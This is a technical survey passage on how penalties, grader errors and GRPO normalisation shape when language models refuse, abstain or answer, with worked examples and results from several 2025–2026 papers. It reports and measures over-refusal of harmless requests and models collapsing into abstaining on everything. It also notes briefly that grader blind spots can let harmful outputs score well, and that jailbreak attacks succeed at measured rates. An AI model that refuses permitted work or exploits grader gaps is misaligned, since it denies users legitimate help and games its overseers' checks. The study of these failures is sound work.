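Answering has a higher expected score than refusing when the probability that the answer is flagged as harmful is below (1 − r)/(1 + λ), where r is the score for a refusal and λ is the penalty for a flagged answer. With λ = 9 and r = 0, this threshold is 10%. If 5% of harmless answers are wrongly flagged and 10% of harmful ones are missed, the probability of a flag reaches 10% when the risk of harm is only about 6%, so the model refuses at a lower risk than intended. A developer who has measured both error rates can correct for them by lowering the penalty. At a 10% risk of harm, the probability of a flag is 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.135, so a penalty of about 6.4 restores the intended threshold.

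The correction relies on averages, but a grader's error rate usually varies by topic. Say a grader wrongly flags 2% of safe answers overall but 15% of safe answers about chemistry. At λ = 9, a safe answer is worth 0.8 on average, but a safe answer about chemistry is worth −0.5. Training then favors refusing chemistry questions. A similar problem arises in classification. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that a single threshold is no longer the best choice when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and tests this on remote-sensing images. The equivalent in training would be a smaller penalty for topics on which the grader wrongly flags more safe answers.

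It also matters whether the grader's errors are random or consistent. If the grader always flags a certain harmless phrase, the model can learn to avoid the phrase and keep answering. Consistent misses are worse. If the grader never flags harmful stories set in a chemistry lab, for example, those stories score 1 every time, and raising λ does nothing to stop them.

### Mild and severe harms

A single λ puts a tasteless joke and a recipe for a nerve agent on the same level. To see what this costs, suppose mild harm deserves a penalty of 1 and severe harm a penalty of 99, with refusals at zero. For two requests, the average score of an answer is:

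| Risk in the request | Graded penalties (1 and 99) | Single penalty (9) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% mild, 0.1% severe | +0.50 | −1.01 |
| 2% severe | −1.00 | +0.80 |

The single penalty wrongly favours refusing the first request, where the likely damage is small, and answering the second, where one answer in fifty is disastrous. No other single value would correct both decisions, because the first request always has the higher expected penalty.

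The theory still applies when penalties are graded. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states Chow's principle in general terms, which is that the best strategy abstains when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the cost of abstaining. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of abstaining varies by input, so the highest risk at which answering is justified can vary too.

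In Elkan's illustration of card payments, the risk of fraud a bank should accept depends heavily on the size of the payment. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Declining a fraudulent payment earns the bank $20, and declining a legitimate one costs it $20. With these figures, the bank should approve a $100 payment if the risk of fraud is below about 15%, but a $10,000 payment only if the risk is below about 2%.

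Grading the penalty by severity also changes which harmful answers training favors. Under a single penalty, a vague hint and a complete recipe get the same score, so a model that has started on a harmful answer scores no better for leaving out the worst part. But with graded penalties, the grader must judge severity as well as harm, and it has little room for error in the top grade. At a penalty of 99, wrongly putting 1% of safe answers in the top grade is enough to reduce the average score for safe answers to zero.

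### Large penalties on rare harms

Suppose one in a thousand answers to a certain kind of request is harmful, and the designer sets the penalty λ to 999 so that the average score of an answer is zero. Most answers still score 1, and a few score −999.

In a batch of 512 answers to such requests, as many outputs as DeepSeek-R1 used per step, there is a 60% chance that no answer is harmful. The batch average is then 1, and answering looks completely safe from the scores alone. One harmful answer lowers the average to about −0.95, and two lower it to −2.9. Requests with a 10% risk and λ = 9 also break even, but a typical batch of 512 answers to them has an average within about 0.13 of zero.

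A larger penalty makes the scores noisier because the penalty is squared in the average squared score. Che and colleagues write this average as q + (1 − q)λ², where q is the chance that the answer is correct and λ is the penalty for a wrong one. If refusals score zero, the variance equals λ at the break-even risk, where answering and refusing have the same expected score. Raising λ from 9 to 999 therefore multiplies the variance by 111, and the developer needs about 111 times as many answers to estimate with the same precision whether answering scores better than refusing.

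This noise carries over into the updates. In a plain policy gradient, most batches push the model slightly towards answering, but occasionally a single harmful output makes a batch push it hard towards refusing. If the training code caps the size of each update, it shrinks these rare large pushes but not the frequent small ones, so the effective penalty is lower than the designer intended. Collecting more prompts that lead the model to produce harmful outputs is usually better than raising the penalty λ further, because a moderate penalty applied to many examples has much the same average effect with less noise.

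### The smallest penalty that guarantees avoidance

A designer may want to rule out a harm altogether instead of trading it against helpfulness. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, ask how large a penalty must be for that. Their setting is an agent, such as a robot, that moves through a series of states until it reaches an end state, which may be a goal or an unsafe state such as a collision. They define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, from every starting point. The "Minmax penalty" is meant to be the smallest penalty that makes the best-scoring policy safe, whatever the other rewards are:

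$$\bar R_{\min}=\min\Big\{R_{\min},\;(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}$$

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards the task can give for a single step. D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps before the agent reaches an end state, over all starting points and all policies that eventually finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. Each pair of policies has a starting point where their chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest such difference across all pairs. It is 1 when every action has only one possible outcome and approaches 0 when outcomes depend entirely on chance.

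In the paper's simplest example, the agent can reach its goal in two steps or an unsafe state in one, and each step scores −1. If entering the unsafe state also scores −1, the best policy goes there because the route is shorter. With D = 2 and C = 1, the formula gives −2, and any score below −2 for the unsafe state makes the best policy go to the goal instead. When actions sometimes fail, C falls and the required penalty grows without limit.

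Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid with a goal worth 1, a cost of 0.1 per step, a patch of lava, and a 25% chance that a random move would replace the chosen one. Agents trained with small penalties often ended in the lava, and those trained with large penalties took longer to learn. Computing D and C exactly is impractical in larger problems, so the researchers also had the agent estimate its own penalty during training, as the gap between the lowest and highest total rewards it had predicted so far. In a simulated robot task where any collision ended the run, the robot trained this way collided far less often than with three standard methods, two of which were designed to respect safety limits, but it also collected less reward.

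A single prompt is enough to check the formula against the break-even risk. Suppose refusing scores 0, a good answer scores 1, and answering has a probability p of causing harm. The task ends after one step, so D = 1. Answering and refusing differ by p in their chance of ending safely, so C = p, and the formula gives a penalty of 1/p. The exact requirement for refusal to score higher on average is a penalty λ > 1/p − 1. At a 10% risk, the formula gives a penalty of 10, but any penalty above 9 is enough.

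The penalty in the 2023 theorem is therefore sufficient here but slightly stricter than necessary. This conflicts with the second half of the theorem, which states that every smaller penalty gives an unsafe policy. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) later restated the result in a poster, also titled *ROSARL*, with lower and upper bounds for the penalty instead of an exact value. They add that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

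The bigger obstacle for language models is the definition of safety. A robot that must reach a goal usually has to accept some risk, but a chat model can always end the exchange harmlessly by refusing, so the policy that minimises harm refuses every request that carries any risk. Over a large set of prompts, C is at most the smallest risk on any prompt. If one harmless-looking request has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the formula gives a penalty of at least a million. A developer who wants a useful assistant has to choose an acceptable risk t instead, and the threshold formula then gives λ = (1 − r)/t − 1. If t is 2% and refusals score zero, λ is 49.

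The theorem also assumes that the designer can recognise every unsafe state. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a penalty of 99 already removes any reason to answer, and the guarantee requires a much larger penalty than that. The theorem covers only harm that ends the task, which suits a chat answer with a single score but not an AI agent that can delete a file and carry on working. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that they treat all unsafe states as equally bad, though "breaking a vase" is less serious than "hitting a baby", and that their agents become very risk-averse as a result. They suggest weighting the penalty by severity in future work.

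Their method for estimating the penalty also needs a value network, which GRPO lacks. GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which changes the size of whatever penalty the designer sets.

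## How group-relative training rescales the penalty

The break-even rule assumes that a penalty of 9 counts nine times as much in the update as the reward for good help. Group-relative training divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. The penalty's weight therefore depends on the other outputs in the group, and in some groups the size of λ has no effect.

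### Groups with only two scores

Suppose a plainly malicious request produces a group of seven refusals and one harmful answer. The refusals score 0 and the harmful answer −λ, so the mean is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8. The harmful answer's advantage is

$$\frac{-\lambda+\lambda/8}{\lambda\sqrt{7}/8}=-\sqrt{7}\approx-2.65$$

and each refusal gets +0.38. The λ has dropped out, so penalties of 0.1 and 1,000 produce the same update. At λ = 0 all eight scores are equal and the group gives no signal. It therefore matters a great deal here whether harm scores zero or below zero, but not how far below. (Training code usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the penalty does have to be large compared with that constant.)

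In any group with two distinct scores, the advantages depend only on how many outputs have each score. If k of the G outputs have the lower score, each of them gets an advantage of −√((G−k)/k). When every output in a group is either good help or harmful, a harmful output gets the same advantage at λ = 0 as at λ = 10, so a zero-floor reward discourages it as strongly as a signed one.

The size of the penalty therefore matters only in groups that contain a helpful answer, a refusal and a harmful answer, and these can be rare. If a model answers a prompt well 90% of the time, refuses 9% of the time and answers harmfully 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight outputs contain a harmful answer, and only about half of those also contain a refusal.

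Rescaling also cancels differences in severity. A tasteless joke that scores −1 among seven refusals gets −2.65 after rescaling, and so does a nerve-agent recipe that scores −99 among seven refusals to another prompt. Grading the penalty by severity has an effect only when a group contains more than two different scores.

Han (2026) encountered this cancellation in *Safety as a Budget* while training Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads text and images, to decline dangerous requests. On a dangerous prompt, each output earned 1 − (1 + λ)h, where h is a scoring model's estimate of the probability that the output gives harmful help. A controller raised λ whenever the average of h exceeded a budget of 10%. Within a group only h varies, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1 + λ. The controller kept raising the penalty, to between 3.2 and 4.7 across three runs, but harm on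 held-out prompts ended at 10.2%, compared with 8.9% for ordinary GRPO with no budget.

### Good help, refusal and harm in one group

With four good answers, three refusals and one harmful output, λ no longer cancels, but it changes all eight advantages.

| Penalty λ | Good help | Refusal | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |
| 10 | +0.50 | +0.21 | −2.62 |
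| 100 | +0.39 | +0.36 | −2.65 |

At λ = 0, the update discourages refusals and harmful outputs equally. At λ = 1, it discourages harmful outputs nearly four times as strongly as refusals. At λ = 10, refusals score above the group mean, so training reinforces them almost as strongly as helpful answers.

The change of sign agrees with the break-even rule. One in five of the answers in this group is harmful, and 20% is the break-even risk at λ = 4, the same λ at which a refusal's advantage is zero. The problem is that the penalty also shrinks the gap between the advantages of good answers and refusals. In a group of four good answers and four refusals, those advantages are +1 and −1, a gap of 2. Replacing one refusal with a harmful output at λ = 10 cuts the gap to 0.28, so the model learns about a seventh as much from this group about whether to help or refuse.

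*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of G outputs can exceed √(G−1) in magnitude. The limit is 2.65 for groups of eight and 3.87 for groups of 16, the size that DeepSeek-R1 used. In the table, the harmful output's advantage has almost reached the limit at λ = 10. Raising the penalty to 100 barely changes that advantage, but it removes most of the remaining difference between good help and refusal. According to the paper, any single extreme reward has this effect, since its advantage does not show how extreme it is and the other outputs' advantages become nearly equal.

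### When answers are rare

The worst distortion occurs on prompts that the model nearly always refuses. A group then contains at most one answer, and its advantage is +√(G−1) if it helps and −√(G−1) if it harms. Che and colleagues show that this replaces any penalty the designer chose with an effective penalty of 1. In their setting of factual questions, the average push towards answering is

$$a\,(2q-1)\sqrt{G-1}$$

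where a is the small probability that the model answers at all and q is the probability that its answer is correct. The expression does not contain λ, and it changes sign at q = 1/2. At λ = 4.5 the designer wants answers only when they are at least 82% likely to be correct, but training encourages every answer that is more than 50% likely to be correct.

Suppose a request carries a 30% risk of harm and λ is 9. The break-even risk is 10%, and answering scores 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 on average, so the model should refuse. But if one response in a group of eight is an answer and the other seven are refusals, rescaling gives the answer +2.65 seven times in ten and −2.65 three times in ten. The average is +1.06, so training makes answering more likely.

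As answers become more common, a group is more likely to contain several, both good and harmful, and the designed penalty starts to affect training again. Above an answer rate of roughly 1/G, training tends to push in the direction the designer's rule intends, so the two effects balance at some intermediate rate. Che and colleagues find that this rate scales with 1/G, and conclude that group size determines how often the model abstains on requests between the designed threshold and the 50% mark. For the request above, a calculation over every possible group of eight, with no KL anchor, gives a balance at an answer rate of nearly one half, although the designer wanted zero.

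Even when the model answers often enough for training to push in the right direction, a harsher penalty soon stops strengthening that push. Che and colleagues calculated the effect for groups of 256 responses, with a model that answers 5% of the time and is correct in 30% of those answers. Raising the penalty λ from 1 to 50 roughly doubled the push against answering, compared with an 87-fold increase in a plain policy gradient.

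They checked the result first by enumerating all possible groups, which matched the formula to three decimals for penalties of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9. They then trained a small four-parameter component that decides whether to answer, using a fixed signal from the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and answers graded in advance. With groups of 64 and 256 and penalties of 1, 4 and 9, the push did not depend on λ at any setting where answers were rare. But they trained the full model with a different estimator, so nobody has yet shown this effect in a complete language model under GRPO. Their analysis also leaves out clipping. At λ = 1 there is nothing to distort, because the designed penalty and the effective penalty are equal. (The same paper shows that penalised training can also collapse into answering nothing, for a separate reason.)

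One possible fix is to discard groups with no variation and sample new ones until the batch is full, as the GRPO variant DAPO does. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the average push per sampled output unchanged. The filter keeps the groups with a single answer, which cause the problem.

### Subtracting only the mean

If dividing by the standard deviation causes the distortion, a developer can leave out that step. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this for a different reason, under the name Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). The standard deviation is small when nearly all outputs to a question succeed or nearly all fail, so dividing by it gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight. With scores of 0 and 1, the division multiplies each score's difference from the mean by about 3 in a group of eight split seven to one, and by 2 in a group split four to four.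 The advantage in Dr. GRPO is the score minus the group mean. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, shows that this matches an older leave-one-out method, RLOO, which compares each output with the average of the others in its group, up to a constant factor of G/(G−1) for a group of G outputs.

Subtracting only the mean keeps the designed penalty. In Che and colleagues' analysis, the average push towards answering is then proportional to an answer's expected score, whatever the answer rate, so it changes sign at the intended threshold. For the request with a 30% risk, a single good answer among seven refusals gets +0.875 and a single harmful one gets −7.875. Weighted by that risk, the average is −1.75, so training discourages answering, as intended.

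In the mixed group at λ = 10, the advantages become +1.75 for good help, +0.75 for refusal and −9.25 for harm. Training still reinforces refusals, because subtracting the mean gives them a positive advantage. The gap between help and refusal is now 1, as it would be without the harmful output. However, rare harmful outputs again cause very large updates.

Outside safety, the evidence mildly favours dropping the division. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that the division generally hurt final performance on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to express uncertainty that matches its actual confidence. The paper's measure of that match was 0.06 higher on average without the division.

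Han's results are less encouraging for mean-only training, which left 13.1% harm without a budget, compared with 8.9% for ordinary GRPO. Smaller update steps may explain some of this gap. For scores between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so not dividing by it at least halves every advantage, which shrinks the updates unless the developer raises the learning rate. In one mean-only run, a fixed λ of 2 did lower harm, from 13.3% to 9.7%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 2% to 4%.

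There is a compromise between the two estimators. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, standardise the reward and the cost separately within each group and only then combine them:

$$A_i=\lambda_R\,\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}-\lambda_C\,\frac{C_i-\bar C}{\sigma_C}$$

Here R is the ordinary reward, C is 1 for an output that breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and the two λs are their weights. If the developer adds reward and cost first and then standardises the total, this multiplies each weight by the ratio of that part's spread to the total's spread, so changing one weight also changes the influence of the other part. With separate standardisation, a single harmful output among refusals receives −2.65 times the cost weight, so a larger weight still produces a larger penalty. Girgis and colleagues point out that their method does not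 preserve the original objective exactly, since it still rescales each part by its own spread. They tested it in a grid world with lava tiles and a battery that runs down, on a driving benchmark and on mathematics, and it kept to the specified limits better than standardising the total.

In Han's experiment this estimator also did best, but only after a second correction. Han had set a budget for refusals of harmless requests as well, and the scoring model estimated the rate of such refusals at 18%, compared with 2% in the labels. The controller therefore raised a penalty on refusals, which worked against the penalty on harm. After Han corrected the scores used for the penalties and budgets, harm fell from 7.6% to 4.8% with separate standardisation and from 11.9% to 6.1% with mean-only advantages.

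### Groups with no safe output

None of these estimators helps when all eight outputs in a group are harmful and get the same score. Every advantage is then zero, whether that score is 0 or −10, with or without the division.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, call this "advantage collapse". They trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts with a score for safe or unsafe, and half of the groups of eight consisted entirely of unsafe outputs. A group gives a safety signal only if it contains both safe and unsafe outputs. If p is now the probability that a single output is safe, the chance of such a mixed group is

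$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

For p = 0.05 and G = 8, this chance is 34%. It falls to 8% at p = 0.01, so the model gets the least correction on the prompts where it needs it most. Larger groups help somewhat. At p = 0.05, doubling the group to 16 raises the chance to 56%.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports a similar imbalance outside safety. In groups of eight, the hardest prompts produced a usable update on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. The hard prompts produced fewer because the scores within their groups varied less often. When those scores did vary, dividing by the standard deviation gave the hard prompts slightly more weight than the easy ones.

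Developers can avoid wasted groups by choosing prompts on which the model is inconsistent. Han started with 598 dangerous prompts and kept only the 130 for which the starting model produced both harmful and harmless outputs in four samples. This saves computation, but it leaves out every prompt on which the model was harmful all four times.

Scores in an all-harmful group may also differ slightly, for example because the reward includes a small term for formatting. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then magnifies that difference. If seven harmful outputs score −10 and an eighth scores −10.01 because of a formatting error, the eighth is rescaled to −2.65 and the others to +0.38, so training would reinforce seven harmful outputs for being properly formatted. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found the same effect in training language-model agents. When every attempt in a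 group failed the task, the division cancelled the coefficient on a small added reward, and that term could dominate the update.

While the safety signal is missing, other parts of the objective continue to act. Chen and colleagues' version of GRPO includes an entropy bonus, a term that rewards varied outputs, as well as the KL anchor. If all the outputs within reach are unsafe and score the same, they show that the best policy is proportional to

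$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}$$

where β is the weight on the KL anchor and η the weight on the entropy bonus. Chen and colleagues set both to 1, so α is 1/2. Two unsafe answers that start at 90% and 10% would move to 75% and 25%. The model is no safer, but its unsafe answers become more varied, and the researchers observed this during training on difficult prompts. They call it "unsafe diversification". The derivation depends on the entropy bonus. With η = 0, α is 1 and nothing flattens.

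### Baselines and answers from outside the group

One way to get a signal from an all-harmful group is to compare its outputs with a baseline from outside the group. If the baseline is fixed at zero, which is the score of a refusal, eight outputs at −10 each get an advantage of −10, and λ matters again. A zero-floor reward still gives no signal with this baseline, but it would with a baseline above zero, such as the average score across the whole batch.

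A developer can also add artificial outputs to the group. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does this for the opposite case, where all outputs are correct, by adding k artificial outputs that score zero. In an all-harmful group, k artificial refusals would give each harmful output an advantage of −√(k/8), which is −0.35 for one refusal and −1 for eight, and again doesn't depend on λ. The magnitude of the advantage grows with k, but the paper found that larger advantages did not improve performance.

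Using a baseline from outside the group mostly spreads the push towards safety over more groups and adds little to its average size. Suppose training adjusts only the log-odds of a safe output, safe outputs score 0, harmful ones score −λ, and the model produces a harmful output with probability p. With a fixed baseline of zero, the expected push towards safety is λp(1−p). Subtracting only the mean of a group of G outputs multiplies that push by (G−1)/G and concentrates it in the few groups that contain both safe and harmful outputs. For p = 0.001 and λ = 10, the push is only about 0.01 even with the fixed baseline. Lowering the score of a harmful output also gives the model no information about what a safe one looks like.

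Training can also directly raise the log-probability of a safe answer written in advance. In the same simplified model, the resulting push on the log-odds is 1 − p, which is close to 1 when safe outputs are rare. In this respect the method resembles ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and it works even if the model never produces a safe answer by itself.

This is one of the four parts of Beacon, Chen and colleagues' method. For each harmful prompt, Beacon adds a term that raises the probability of a safe reference answer, including its reasoning. It also filters the sampled outputs by advantage, pairing the highest with the lowest, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, and keeping the 75% of pairs with the widest gaps. A reward that depends on whether the prompt is harmful and an extra KL anchor for harmless prompts only are the remaining parts, which protect helpfulness.

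Chen and colleagues trained four reasoning models and averaged four error rates: harmful responses on three benchmarks and refusals of safe prompts on XSTest. ThinkSafe, the strongest competing method on the Qwen3 models, uses supervised fine-tuning. Beacon uses ThinkSafe's training data, with the safe answers in that data as references.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
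| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 24.9% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 15.5% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 6.3% |

Plain GRPO made the smallest model slightly worse and raised its rate of harmful responses on the StrongREJECT benchmark from 8% to 32%. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B it reduced harm considerably but raised over-refusal from 0.4% to 25.6%. With Beacon, over-refusal was between 0.4% and 1.2% on all four models, and accuracy on mathematics and science questions was slightly higher than before training. Human graders and GPT-6 gave similar error rates for Qwen3-8B. Four automated attacks designed to break a model's safety training succeeded an average of 1.3% of the time with Beacon, about 10 percentage points less than with GRPO.

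Three other methods designed to prevent advantage collapse (NGRPO, GDPO and MDP-GRPO) did no better than plain GRPO on Qwen3-8B. Their average errors were between 16.1% and 16.5%. This fits the argument that a nonzero advantage is not enough without an example of a safe answer.

The tests that remove parts of Beacon fit that argument less well. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO with the filter alone had a safety error of 5.2%, down from 15.5%, although filtering can't create a signal in a group where all the scores are equal. Adding the safe references lowered the error to 2.4% and doubled the share of safe outputs sampled for harmful prompts, from about 24% to 50%. It also raised over-refusal from 10.2% to 14.4%, but adding the two parts that protect helpfulness lowered over-refusal to 1.2%. The 2.4% can't be the same four-part average as in the main results, because an over-refusal rate of 14.4% would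 alone add 3.6 points to that average. Removing the filter from the complete method raised the error from 1.9% to 5.4%, and removing the references instead raised it to 4.7%. So the references help, but advantage collapse explains only part of the improvement.

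## Experiments that score wrong answers below "I don't know"

Factual questions allow the most controlled comparison of zero and negative scores. A model's answer to "In which year did this treaty take effect?" is correct, wrong or an abstention such as "I don't know", and a grader can check it against a known answer. Researchers can change the score for one of these outcomes, retrain the same model on the same questions and count how often each outcome occurs. Here (1, 0, −λ) means a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer.

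### Confidence targets

Language models often give false answers confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation encourage this by rewarding guesses over admissions of uncertainty, as happens when a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t and the scoring rule in a test's instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and it scores 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake. This is Chow's rule in reverse, since the designer picks the threshold and derives λ from it. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but with that penalty answering has a positive expected score at any confidence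 above 67%.) Students might complain that they can't tell when a guess is worth the risk if the penalty is unspecified, and stating the target answers that complaint.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis launched in 2025, already gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Che and colleagues report that only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero at the launch, so nearly all the others gave more wrong answers than correct ones. Newer models may do better.

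The size of the penalty affects rankings too. Che and colleagues re-scored published results from four groups of models and found eight pairs of models that swap places at some penalty below 2.3. In one pair, a model with 16% accuracy overtakes one with 39%.

### A penalty of zero against a penalty of one

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly compared two rewards by training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. Both rewards gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but one gave −1 for an abstention and the other gave 0. The researchers tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents.

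The reward (1, −1, −1) is equivalent to the zero-floor reward (1, 0, 0), so the experiment compares λ = 0 with λ = 1. The table shows the average percentages of correct and wrong answers over the four question sets. Nearly all the remaining outputs are abstentions.

| Model | Before training: correct / wrong | (1, −1, −1): correct / wrong | (1, 0, −1): correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
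| Llama, without | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Qwen, without | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

With λ = 0, the models almost stopped abstaining. With λ = 1, they gave three to eight fewer wrong answers for each correct answer they lost. The difference was largest on a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. The Llama model trained with λ = 1 abstained on 84.5% of these questions and was wrong on the other 15.5%, while the one trained with λ = 0 was wrong on nearly all of them.

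Wei and colleagues rank methods mainly by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Scoring with (1, 0, −1) trains a model to maximise this same quantity, so the ranking favours their method, and the separate counts of correct and wrong answers are better evidence. Three different language models used as judges gave similar figures, so the results don't depend much on the choice of judge. The training also didn't hurt Llama on school mathematics, where its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6% and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%.

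The researchers also found that the share of abstentions rose during training in groups with abstentions and wrong answers but no correct answer, and fell in groups with abstentions and at least one correct answer. With (1, −1, −1), a group of only abstentions and wrong answers produces no update, so nothing counteracts the groups with a correct answer, which train the model not to abstain.

### Varying the score for "I don't know"

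Instead of changing the penalty for wrong answers, some experiments keep the scores for correct and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and change the score a for abstaining. The triple (1, a, −1) is equivalent to a penalty of

$$\lambda=\frac{1+a}{1-a}$$

and answering pays when the chance of being correct is above (1 + a)/2. A score of −0.5 for abstaining therefore corresponds to a penalty of one third, and a score of 0.5 to a penalty of 3.

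Wei and colleagues tried both on CRAG with Llama. At a = −0.5 the model answered 57.7% of questions correctly and 26.9% wrongly. At a = 0 the figures were 56.6% and 19.4%, and at a = 0.5 they were 50.5% and 15.8%. They conclude that a = 0 is best, but they judge by the λ = 1 formula. A developer who values an abstention at half a correct answer would prefer the model trained with a = 0.5, which scores 0.52 per question by that standard, versus 0.49 for a = 0.

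Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested four values of *a* on two smaller models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B. They took multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance exam questions, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

| Score for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
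|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage has a standard error of up to five points, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstentions is far too large to be noise. Before training and without the fifth option, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. Granite's accuracy is above the break-even level in the first two rows and below it in the last two, where it mostly stopped answering. Qwen's accuracy is above the break-even level in every row, although only just in the last. This suggests that a model is at risk of abstaining on most questions when answering every question would score worse on average than answering none. Jha and colleagues attribute the difference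 to model size, and two models are too few to separate these explanations.

On MATH, a set of open-ended mathematics problems, the score for abstaining had no effect at first. Granite chose "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training, so the algorithm had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and at a = −0.25 the trained model never abstained. Jha and colleagues then added a step before reinforcement learning, in which they fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" on the problems it had got wrong. With this step, the model abstained on 96.1% of problems and solved 1.9% at a = 0. At a = −0.5, it abstained on 44.4% and solved 21.3%, less than half of the 49.6% it solved originally. Fine-tuning on data with 30% randomly chosen abstentions reduced correct answers less. Compared with the original model given the option to abstain, wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and correct ones from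 46% to 35% at a = −0.5.

### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) also saw a model stop answering. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with (1, 0, −1) on NaturalQuestions, another set of factual questions, using batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256. Accuracy dropped early in all three runs. At a batch size of 64, abstentions quickly reached 100%. Every output then had the same score, so the reward produced no further updates.

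Gao and colleagues trace the problem to groups that contain abstentions and wrong answers but no correct answer. Early in training, these are the most common of the groups that affect how often a model abstains. Since they have only two distinct scores, λ cancels, so a milder penalty would not have weakened their push towards abstaining.

Their remedy, KARL, checks whether any output in the group is correct. If one is, the model has shown that it can answer, and both abstentions and wrong answers score −1. If none is, an abstention scores +1 and a wrong answer −1. Training has two stages. The first applies these rules to half of the questions and, for the other half, scores a correct answer 1 and anything else 0. This is meant to teach the model to answer more questions before it learns when to abstain. The second stage applies KARL's rules to all questions.

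| Training on NaturalQuestions | Llama: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

Whether KARL improves on (1, 0, −1) depends on the model. On Llama it adds 7.8 points of correct answers and 5.2 points of wrong ones, so about 60% of the extra answers are correct, and they raise the total score at λ = 1. On Qwen it adds 14.4 points of correct answers but 19.1 points of wrong ones, which lowers the total score under (1, 0, −1). Gao and colleagues' reliability measure ranks KARL first on both models, but it gives a model that always abstains a score of zero, the same as a model that is always wrong.

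The new scores probably matter less than the first training stage. In a group without a correct answer, scores of +1 and −1 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and −1, so KARL's rules can have a different effect from (1, 0, −1) only in groups with a correct answer. When Gao and colleagues used KARL's rules from the start, without the mixed first stage, Llama gave 36.0% correct and 14.0% wrong answers, close to the result for (1, 0, −1). When they used (1, 0, 0) for all of the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

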